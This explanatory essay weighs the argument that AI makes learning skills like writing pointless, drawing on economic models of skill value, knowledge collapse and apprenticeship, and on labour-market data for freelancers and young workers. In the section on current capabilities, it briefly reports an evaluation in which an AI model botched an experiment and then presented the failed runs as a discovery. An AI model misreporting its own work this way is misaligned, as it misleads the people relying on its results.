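# Does AI Make Human Skills Obsolete? The Deskilling Argument and the Replies to It

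## The claim that AI makes learning a skill pointless

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. People first worried about it in workshops and factories. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived, the worry has spread to thinking, writing and speaking, which almost everyone spends years learning at school. Some people go further and conclude that if artificial intelligence (AI) does these things better than most of us, there is no longer much point in learning them.

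### Villasenor on writing

John Villasenor, who teaches undergraduate writing classes at UCLA, made the strongest published case for the claim that AI makes learning a skill pointless in a May 2025 Brookings essay, *AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt*. He argues that most students will not lead lives centred on writing. They will write progress reports, meeting summaries, cover letters and occasional notes telling a neighbour how to feed the cat, and AI can produce all of these quickly with a little supervision.

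He makes exceptions for novelists, reporters, screenwriters, columnists, attorneys and academics. He says they will still need to write well, and AI will add to their expertise without fully replacing it. This concession is bigger than it looks, because a school cannot tell which fifteen-year-olds will become attorneys. If the skill takes years to build, someone has to start teaching it before students have chosen a career.

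Villasenor accepts as valid the argument that writing trains the mind, but he predicts that people will still choose AI for its efficiency, much as they chose the keyboard despite an earlier argument for penmanship. In 1866 H.C. Spencer wrote that penmanship called on "all the higher powers of the mind", including perception, memory, judgment and taste. Villasenor accepts that these benefits were substantial and that typists give them up, but people switched to keyboards because they gained far more than they lost.

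The analogy is weaker than it first appears, whatever the evidence on handwriting turns out to be. A keyboard forms the letters but leaves the typist to work out what to say. AI can work that out too, so how little people lost by switching to typing is a poor guide to what they would lose by relying on AI. Villasenor is also partly forecasting what people will do, and someone could accept that forecast and still think people will be worse off.

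His point about fairness seems harder to answer. Until recently, writing well took an education that many people had neither the time nor the money for. Now anyone can produce a well-written document in almost any language, and Villasenor thinks it elitist to lament this. He adds that colleges have a financial stake, since they charge tuition partly to teach long-form writing that their graduates will rarely use. AI gives people good documents rather than the ability to write them, but for someone applying for a job in a second language, the document matters more.

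Villasenor still wants schools to teach students to judge a text for flow, organisation, clarity and logic, and to polish it, often with more AI. He considers hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes produce, a solvable problem. Users can delete whatever they cannot easily verify, and he expects better software to catch most of the rest within a few years. He also argues that a poor writer can still judge writing, just as someone who cannot play the piano can tell a skilled pianist from an unskilled one. His case depends heavily on that comparison, and research on how well people check AI's work can test it.

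### The argument in steps

The Brookings essay is only about writing, but the same reasoning would apply to coding, translation or public speaking. Below is the general form of the argument, with the main reply to each step.

1. AI does the task better than most people would after learning it. *Reply: people still need the skill, to think clearly or to catch AI's mistakes.*
2. AI is cheap and always available. *Reply: that could change, so the skill is worth keeping in case it is needed.*
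3. The skill's value lies in its output. *Reply: some skills are worth having for their own sake.*
4. So learning the skill is not worth the effort. *Reply: the effort may be modest, if some regular practice alongside AI preserves the skill.*

Deciding whether to learn a skill is an investment decision. Economists call knowledge and skill human capital because acquiring them takes time and money now and brings returns later. The learner should compare that investment with how much more they can achieve with the skill and AI together than with AI alone. If the result is the same either way, even a cheap course is a waste.

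A person's skill can still improve the result when AI is better at the task. A lawyer who drafts more slowly and clumsily than an AI system may still get a better contract out of it than a client would, because the lawyer knows what to ask for and what to cross out. Villasenor's exception for the writing professions is essentially the same point.

Two of the replies use the concepts of option value, from economics, and intrinsic value, from philosophy. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when the future is uncertain, beyond any value from using it today. A spare tyre has option value even on trips without a puncture. Intrinsic value is the value something has for its own sake, apart from what it produces. An amateur violinist may have good reason to practise even though they can hear a better performance at any time for almost nothing.

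### What AI can do in late 2026

Whether AI does a task better than a person depends on the task, and the answer changes every few months. On some very hard technical problems, AI is already beyond nearly everybody. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. AI does less well on complete pieces of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects that took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept its work. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行*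 (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. Some of that rise came from adding a second AI agent, which played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, according to the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. The best system therefore still fails on more than half of the projects, though that figure is unlikely to last. The projects also lean towards design, video, 3D modelling and data work, so the scores are weak evidence of how well AI writes prose.

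The remaining failures are mostly matters of judgment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and marked it as they would an employee's. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, which counts as a failed task because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Yet Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested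 those two newer models and four others and found that none met the employee standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website. It produced months' worth of scholarship with no major errors that he could find, but the first version was joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until he pointed it out.

For everyday writing, the evidence mostly favours Villasenor. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, since they had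 already written their own.

The results for literary prose are more mixed. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred excerpts by writers from graduate writing programmes 82.7% of the time when the AI had only a prompt and some examples. After the researchers trained the AI further on a particular author's books, both experts and ordinary readers preferred the AI. Ordinary readers may prefer AI writing even without that extra training. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, described research in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them. AI systems are better at recognising AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), two leading models were asked to name the company behind a text, and both were right for 98% of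 the texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

Speaking is harder to hand over to AI than writing. AI can draft a speech and hold a conversation in a synthetic voice, but a person in a meeting or an argument has to answer on the spot, usually with no chance to consult anything. For speaking, then, the weak step in the case against learning the skill is the assumption that AI will be available when it is needed.

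### Three claims that people run together

"AI is making skills obsolete" can mean several things. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Samuel Greengard moves between three of them within a few paragraphs: skills may erode when people stop maintaining them, untrained people using AI can do the same work, which drives down wages, and younger workers miss out on what they would have learned alongside experts. All three may be happening at once, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

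Skill obsolescence occurs when a skill loses economic or practical value because something else does the job better or more cheaply. The person need not lose the ability. In one of Greengard's examples, gunpowder put archers out of work, but they could still shoot.

Deskilling, by contrast, happens to the person, and it can happen while the skill is still in demand. A doctor who reads scans with AI every day might get worse at reading them alone, even though the hospital still pays for that ability.

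Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which people used to learn it. It differs from deskilling because nobody loses a skill they already had. At a law firm where trainees leave all the drafting to AI, for example, the partners could be as skilled as ever, but the firm may have a serious problem when they retire. Until then, the partners' skill could become more valuable rather than obsolete, because fewer people have it.

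The three reinforce one another. When a skill pays less, people practise it less and fewer bother to learn it. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A fall in translators' pay, for example, does not show that translators have got worse at translating. Losing a skill does not always matter, either, as many people who once had good handwriting have never missed it.

The word "deskilling" sums up Harry Braverman's argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers cheapen labour by splitting a craft into simple tasks and moving the planning to managers. Many readers took Braverman to mean that work only ever gets simpler, but he thought that claim too simple, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025). He wrote about what employers do to jobs, whereas people who use the word about AI usually mean what happens to people's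 abilities.

### Doing well and learning

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system. It can be harmless. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, give the example of adults who already know arithmetic and use a calculator with little or no damage to their abilities. Where offloading does lead to deskilling, they expect a gradual and partial decline as people practice less. The general term for this is skill decay, the weakening of a learned ability over time through lack of practice, whatever the reason, as when a pianist can't play because of a broken wrist.

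To measure learning, researchers have to separate how well a person does a task with AI (assisted performance) from how well the same person does it without AI (unaided performance). Learning is a lasting change in what a person can do, and good performance during practice does not prove it. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial by Wiles and colleagues in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants did data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better work than those without it and were more confident in what AI could do. But they were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills, so the quality of the work was a misleading measure of who had learned more.

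The most convincing evidence on such questions comes from randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If the standard deviation is 10 points and the AI group scores 5 points lower, the groups differ by a d of 0.5. Researchers usually call a d of about 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

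Some dispute that the unaided score is the right one to look at. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a tool can become part of a person's thinking if the person relies on it steadily enough. On their view, testing a habitual AI user without AI is a little like testing someone's eyesight without their glasses. The result is real, but it matters only to the extent that the person has to manage without AI.

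## Economic models of what a skill is worth once AI has it

The standard investment rule is to learn a skill if the extra earnings, discounted to their value today, exceed the cost. Money that arrives later is worth less because money in hand could earn interest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $5,000 a year from now is worth about $4,760 today.

### How long a skill has to pay

Suppose a skill costs $20,000 to learn, counting both the fees and the pay the student gives up while studying, and then adds $5,000 a year to their earnings. Without discounting, the student would recover the cost in four years. At 5% it takes about 4.6 years, which is the value of T that solves this equation:

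5,000 × (1 − 1.05^−T) ÷ 0.05 = 20,000

| How long the extra pay lasts | Its value at the end of the course | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $9,300 | −$10,700 |
| 3 years | $13,600 | −$6,400 |
| 4.6 years | $20,000 | 0 |
| 10 years | $38,600 | +$18,600 |
| 40 years | $85,800 | +$65,800 |

The extra pay starts only when the course ends, so longer courses are riskier. If AI wipes out that extra pay in five years, someone who starts a two-year course today will get three years of higher pay and lose about $6,400 overall. If AI takes ten years, they will get eight years of higher pay and gain about $12,300.

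Nobody knows when AI will wipe out the premium, so a student has to average over the possibilities. A student who thinks the premium is equally likely to last three years or forty should value it at about $49,700 and take the course, despite a 50% chance of losing money. Suppose instead that each year AI has the same chance of wiping out the premium before that year's extra pay comes in. The course then breaks even if that chance is 16% a year, which means AI would arrive in about six years on average.

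How much of the premium remains once AI can do the work matters as much to a student as when that happens. If the premium falls to $1,000 a year after three years, rather than to nothing, the skill is worth about $28,000 over a 40-year career and the course still pays. The premium could also rise if skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled people do.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that comparative advantage will always leave people something useful to do. Even someone who is worse than AI at everything should do whatever they are least bad at, and leave AI free for the rest.

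Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or make 10 diagnoses in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or make 0.2 diagnoses. The AI is ten times as fast at reports and fifty times as fast at diagnoses. The person should write reports, because each hour they spend writing one saves the AI six minutes, enough time for it to make another diagnosis. The person could make only a fifth of a diagnosis in that hour.

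Comparative advantage gives a person a role, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run, writes ten reports in that hour, and anyone can run as many copies as they like. Each report then costs 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that for one. A person who writes one report an hour can therefore earn at most 10 cents an hour.

Learning a better-paid skill does not help much either. Suppose a medical course makes the person ten times as fast at diagnosis, so they can make 2 diagnoses an hour. They should then switch to diagnosis, which pays them 20 cents an hour. Over a 2,000-hour working year, the course raises their pay by $200.

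The result changes if AI is scarce. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $500, a machine-written report would cost $50, and a person could charge up to $50 for an hour's work. People who cite comparative advantage to show that wages will hold up are therefore assuming that AI will stay scarce or expensive. They could also be assuming that AI cannot do some things at all, which is a different argument and probably a better one.

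### The bottleneck argument

In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd (2025) argues that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces but raises the value of those it cannot. When one part of a job becomes cheap, the remaining parts limit how much can be produced, so employers will pay more for people who can do them.

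His main example is the bank teller. Cash machines automated part of the teller's job, and as they became much more common in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and total teller employment kept rising. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. But employment peaked in 2008 and has since declined, probably because online banking automated more of the work and let customers do without the branch.

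Todd thinks the same could happen to workers in general. He cites a model by Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold while people are still needed for some tasks, then crash in the late 2030s when AI takes over the last of them. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the same model rise indefinitely, because everyone does that 1% while the rest of the economy keeps growing. He also takes seriously the possibility that full automation would push wages below subsistence.

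A forecast that depends so heavily on the last 1% of tasks is hard to interpret, because nobody can say today whether AI will eventually do 99% of tasks or all of them. The 99% case also requires people to be able to move into the work that is left, which a 55-year-old translator may find hard.

Another qualification to the bottleneck argument is that the work left to people may be easy. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain that the effect on wages depends on which tasks a machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the job becomes harder, fewer people qualify, and those who do earn more. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall, even though each worker produces more. A clinic that uses AI for diagnosis may still need someone to take blood samples, but it won't have to pay that person a doctor's wage.

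Todd's predictions for writing are mixed. He lists routine writing and translation among the skills with an uncertain future, but he expects taste and the ability to build a trusting relationship with an audience to gain value. Villasenor takes a fairly similar view and would have schools teach students to judge and polish text that AI has drafted.

### AI's abilities do not stand still

Anyone who follows the bottleneck argument must predict what AI will be bad at by the time they finish learning. Michael Dickens argues in Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) that people do this badly because they assume AI will get better at what it already does but acquire no new abilities. In 2021 AI could not reliably do arithmetic, yet by August 2026 it was answering century-old conjectures every week. Dickens says that anyone extrapolating from the past few years should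 expect AI to learn the things it currently does poorly.

He gives the example of "LLM whisperers", who in 2023 worked hard to learn how to phrase requests so that language models would perform better. Within a couple of years the models worked well with ordinary requests, and the skill had lost nearly all its value. He also doubts the advice to learn a trade, and would not be surprised if robots outperformed the best human electricians by 2029.

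Todd's essay is some evidence for this view. In June 2025 he listed novel conceptual insight among the things language models were not very good at, and that assessment already looks dated. He did warn that his list could change and advised readers to avoid long training periods.

In practice, the two disagree less than they seem to. A skill that raises earnings by $5,000 a year for only two years is worth about $9,300 today, so it is still a good investment if it costs $1,000 to learn. Dickens's objection is much more serious for skills that take many years to learn. Writing and reasoning are such skills, and schools have to decide whether to teach them long before anyone knows what they will be worth.

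### Schools may teach the wrong skills

Andrew Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, worries that schools will respond to AI by moving in the wrong direction. In his model, a planner divides a fixed amount of student time between routine thinking, such as basic coding or data entry, and skills that are harder to reduce to rules, such as negotiation or critical thinking. AI makes the routine skill easier to teach but also replaces it at work.

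A naive planner values both skills at the wages they earned before AI spread. Because an hour of coding lessons now produces more coding skill than before, this planner moves time into coding. An informed planner also accounts for the lower wages coding will pay, and moves time out of it. The two planners start with the same timetable, but their timetables diverge as AI spreads.

Peterson partly assumes this result. The naive planner never rechecks wages, however far they fall, and the informed planner's response depends on the fall in wages outweighing the improvement in teaching. If schools reassessed the labour market every few years, they would still lag behind it, but the gap need not keep growing. The model is more convincing as a warning about schools that judge themselves by test scores, since those scores could rise while the skills they measure lose value.

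Limited evidence suggests that the skills AI helps to teach also tend to be the ones it can replace. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and compared their answers for 90 skills with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each one at work. The rank correlation was 0.377, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Skills with clear procedures and checkable answers tended to score high on both. The educators were a small convenience sample, and both rankings are predictions rather than measurements of what has happened in classrooms or workplaces.

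An extension of the model covers persistence and other traits that schools do not usually grade. Peterson assumes that students develop these traits partly by struggling with hard material, so they develop them less when a school uses AI to remove the struggle. Even a school that forecast wages perfectly would make this mistake if it considered only wages.

Another extension divides a skill into three levels. People with basic knowledge can use AI and notice some of its errors. Experts can design and supervise complex systems. People in between do the work that AI replaces most directly, so they earn no more than people with only basic knowledge. An informed planner therefore either stops at the basic level or continues to expertise.

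Suppose basic coders earn $40,000, intermediate coders $38,000 and experts $80,000. The years it takes to become an intermediate coder are wasted unless the student goes on to become an expert. Whether becoming an expert is worthwhile depends on what else the student could have learned in that time. In the formal model, pay for basic skill also falls as AI spreads, but it stays at or above pay for intermediate skill.

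This seems plausible for writing, where most people could learn enough to direct AI and a few could become very good. But Peterson's planner can choose expertise and be sure of getting it. A real student has to pass through an intermediate level of skill, may run out of money or talent there, and could find that AI has meanwhile raised the level that counts as expert.

### Knowledge collapse

The discussion so far has been about whether learning a skill is worthwhile for the learner. Other people benefit too, so individuals who choose sensibly for themselves may still learn less than would be best for everyone.

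Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how this could go wrong:

1. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge.
2. People who work through their own case also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system, and may also post an explanation that helps others.
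3. They make the effort for the sake of their own case, because one person's contribution to general knowledge makes almost no difference to that person.
4. AI gives accurate advice about the particular case, so people make less effort.
5. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and people are now adding less to it.
6. With less general knowledge to apply, effort pays even less, and people cut it again.

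Nobody in this story is lazy or mistaken. Each person does better by taking the advice, given what everyone else is doing.

If the elasticity of effort is above 4, the decline can end in collapse, leaving a society stuck with no general knowledge. An elasticity of 4 means that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%.

The number comes from what happens when the stock of general knowledge, X, is already very small. Keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 6, they choose effort proportional to X³, which is much smaller than X² when X is close to zero, so the remaining knowledge disappears. If the elasticity is 2, they choose effort proportional to X, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers.

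Even with an elasticity above 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep most of it while AI's advice is only moderately accurate. Beyond a critical level of accuracy, it loses all of that knowledge in the long run, however much it started with. With an elasticity below 4, this total loss does not occur, but more accurate advice still leaves people with less general knowledge and, beyond some point, worse off overall.

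In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model from July, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) rightly complain that people on social media turned this conditional result into a guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. But they also suggest that a low elasticity would let AI and shared knowledge thrive together, which is too optimistic a reading of the model. Even in the version with no trap, welfare falls towards zero as AI's advice becomes extremely accurate.

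Their most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity. It probably varies a lot between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences to keep and can face legal action for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise note that compulsory years of medical training make effort less elastic. People whose effort nobody monitors may cut back much more. Kallel and El Louadi propose giving teams AI at different times and comparing how much each contributes to shared documentation. This would measure the short-run response, but the model depends on the long-run one.

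The evidence on shared knowledge is suggestive at best. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may be reasoning less, or doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. AI companies' usage records don't settle whether people are learning less either. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records cover millions of conversations without showing what the users can do unaided. The experiments that measure unaided ability have at most about a thousand participants.

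Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. This is partly unfair, because Acemoglu and colleagues consider the possibility in an extension of their model, where general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But they hold AI's own discoveries fixed while the advice improves. If the same progress improves both, general knowledge could grow. Given how much original mathematics and physics AI now produces, this assumption looks like the weakest part of the pessimistic case, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

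The appraisal's other objections are weaker. Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, and that fear, like later alarms about printing and the internet, proved exaggerated. Kallel and El Louadi take this as a reason to be less confident in the alarm about AI, but they concede that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted thoughts, whereas AI can do the reasoning. They also argue, correctly, that the model omits new kinds of knowledge that people and AI might develop together, though nobody yet knows how valuable that knowledge will be.

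The two papers differ most on what to do. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI's advice less accurate, and first withholding it altogether for a period if general knowledge has fallen too far. It is hard to imagine a company agreeing to this, or voters approving if a government required it of medical AI. Kallel and El Louadi prefer to improve the ways people share and pool what they know, which always helps in the original model. They add that if most people in a field rely on AI for a long time and its advice does not get worse, the predicted damage to shared knowledge is probably not happening, which would count against the theory.

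A related model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the skill of checking AI's work. Everyone benefits from having people around who can spot its errors, but someone who stops practising considers only their own loss. People also feel pressure to use more AI because others do, even if they would all prefer to use less.

### Who learns from whom

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the collapse model for leaving out overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its results about stability. Older people could presumably pass on their knowledge. Enrique Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model with overlapping generations and finds a different way for automation to do harm.

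Ide is interested in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot fully write down and have to pick up by working with someone who has it. The argument goes like this:

1. Novices learn by working for an expert, and later become as good as the expert who taught them.
2. They have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, so they pay for the training with their labour.
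3. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay to work for them, but wages cannot fall below zero.
4. When machines take over routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices, and some novices have to work for weaker experts instead.
5. Output rises at first, because the machines are better at the routine tasks and more experts now have staff.
6. The displaced novices become weaker experts, and then train the next generation less well.

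In Ide's example, automation reduces the number of novices per working expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68%, but its growth from one generation to the next drops from about 30% to about 10%. By the third generation, output is slightly below what it would have been without the automation. The example illustrates how a large early gain can hide a long-run loss, but its numbers are not estimates for any real economy.

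Every novice in this example still has a job. If Ide is right, much of the damage could be absent from figures on pay and hiring, because they do not show who is training whom. Anyone who gets a place with a top expert may find the skill more valuable than before, so the model gives young people no reason to stop learning.

The conclusion reverses if automation lets the best experts take on more work. A senior lawyer who needs half as many trainees per case, but handles three times as many cases, will train more people than before. New tasks that require novices would also speed up learning. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, partly because experts have limited attention. The model assumes that novices learn mainly from the expert they work for. If AI became good at teaching practical judgment, working under a top expert would matter less.

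### Who pays for training

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether it will remain profitable to train anyone. Even before AI, firms were reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a rival could hire the worker afterward, as the economist Gary Becker observed. Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that professional firms solved this problem by having juniors do useful routine work while they learned. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, pay the associate much less, and use the difference to cover training.

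Junior lawyers do work such as reviewing contracts in exchange for training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two ways AI affects this bargain, a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor rises because AI can review contracts almost for free, so juniors lose that work and have to know more before they are useful to the firm. The ceiling rises because a fully trained lawyer can do more with AI than without it, which makes training more valuable. If the floor rises faster than the ceiling, firms have less reason to train people.

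In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice produces $100,000 of work a year, the fully trained worker would have to produce more than about $272,000 for the guarantee to hold. Below that level, training might still be worthwhile.

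The danger is greatest in professions where AI does nearly everything a beginner can do but adds little to what an expert can do. It is smaller where experts use AI to take on much more ambitious work. Governments could also reduce the problem by subsidising training, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wage costs for some programmes, or trainees could agree to work for lower pay afterwards. Kellogg Insight reports that Rayo prefers to change what universities teach, so that graduates can already add something to what AI produces when they start work. Garicano warns in Silicon Continent that any such solution has to allow for AI continuing to improve, which will keep raising the level graduates need to reach.

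## Labour-market data on pay and hiring for skills AI has

If AI is making a skill obsolete, employers should already be paying less for it or hiring fewer people who have it. The evidence of this is fairly good for freelance writing and translation. It is more mixed for young office workers, partly because their jobs combine many skills, and researchers disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

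### Freelance writing and translation

Freelance platforms tend to show changes early, because clients buy one piece of work at a time and can stop whenever they like. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Compared with freelancers in less affected fields, writers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less.

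The study found no evidence that a strong record protected freelancers, and some signs that top freelancers lost more than the rest. This counts against the idea that workers should respond to AI by becoming experts. But the study covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when clients were still finding out what it could do.

A later study, *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025), found larger effects. It sorted job postings from a freelancing platform into 116 groups by skill. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20–50% below the trend expected without ChatGPT. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Total demand for freelancers rose over the same period, so a general drop in spending does not explain the decline.

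Data on translation go back further because Google Translate was widely used years before chatbots. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local labour markets across the United States. Each additional percentage-point rise in Google Translate use was associated with translator employment growth about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimate that the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023 without machine translation. This is an estimate of lost growth, so the total number of translator jobs could still have grown.

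They also found that fewer employers asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, Japanese or French in job advertisements where machine translation had spread further. For most people deciding whether to study a language, this matters more than what happened to translators, because few will translate for a living but many hope that Spanish will help them get a job in sales or nursing. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's, since places that use Google Translate heavily may differ from other places in ways that also affect hiring.

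### Which tasks the machine takes

Average pay in an occupation can be a misleading measure of what a skill is worth. In an earlier paper, *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson tested their argument about simple and expert tasks on US occupations from 1980 to 2018. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall where technology removed the simpler tasks, and the opposite tended to happen where it removed the expert ones.

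Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine record-keeping, and computers took over much of it, so a simple count of automated tasks would predict similar outcomes for both.

1. An accounting clerk once spent much of the day copying figures and adding them up. Software took that over and left the harder work, such as finding out why two sets of books disagree. Fewer people can do that, so pay rose while the number of clerks fell.
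2. An inventory clerk once had to keep track of what was in stock and what was running out. Computers took over that part and left more of the simple physical work. More people can do that, so pay fell while the number of clerks rose.

Neither result fits the claim that automation makes workers worthless. But someone who had spent years getting good at mental arithmetic would have had little use for it in either job, even though accounting clerks were earning more. Rising pay in an occupation therefore does not show that every skill in it has kept its value.

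The same could happen to people who write at work. A reporter's pay could rise if AI summarises meetings, leaving more time to find and persuade sources. But if AI does the composing and someone only has to paste the result into a website, the job will probably pay less because more people can do it.

### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on AI and young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

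The studies measured an occupation's exposure to AI in two main ways. The first uses ratings produced with GPT-4 of how far a language model could help with each of the occupation's tasks. The second uses records of what people actually ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, and separates requests in which a person hands over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude.

They ranked occupations by the first measure and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

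The gap came from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly work with it.

Pay has barely moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young workers. Base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so when a skill loses value, they may hire fewer people at the old salary.

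In the same two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. This is the strongest evidence against reading these figures as proof that the skills are obsolete, because experienced workers should also be losing their jobs if employers no longer needed anyone who could program or write reports. Employers seem to have lost interest mainly in what a beginner can do.

One explanation is that AI is better at codified knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach from a textbook, than at tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth for young workers in occupations relying on codified knowledge, and faster growth for older workers in those relying on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remains statistically significant after they allow for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. If the explanation is right, it is bad news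 for schools, which mostly teach codified knowledge, although people usually need some codified knowledge before they can acquire the tacit kind.

### How much of the gap is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Critics quickly offered other explanations for their first results in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose shortly before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates now look unlikely to be the main cause. The estimate barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates fell. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

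Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because the two studies used different data.

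Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. Among young workers, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to about 9 points. It is unclear which figure is more accurate. The smaller one is better if graduates fared worse for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing what graduates learned, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

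The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Relative to the least exposed jobs, youth employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the end of the boom does not explain the remaining 17, which came after November 2022.

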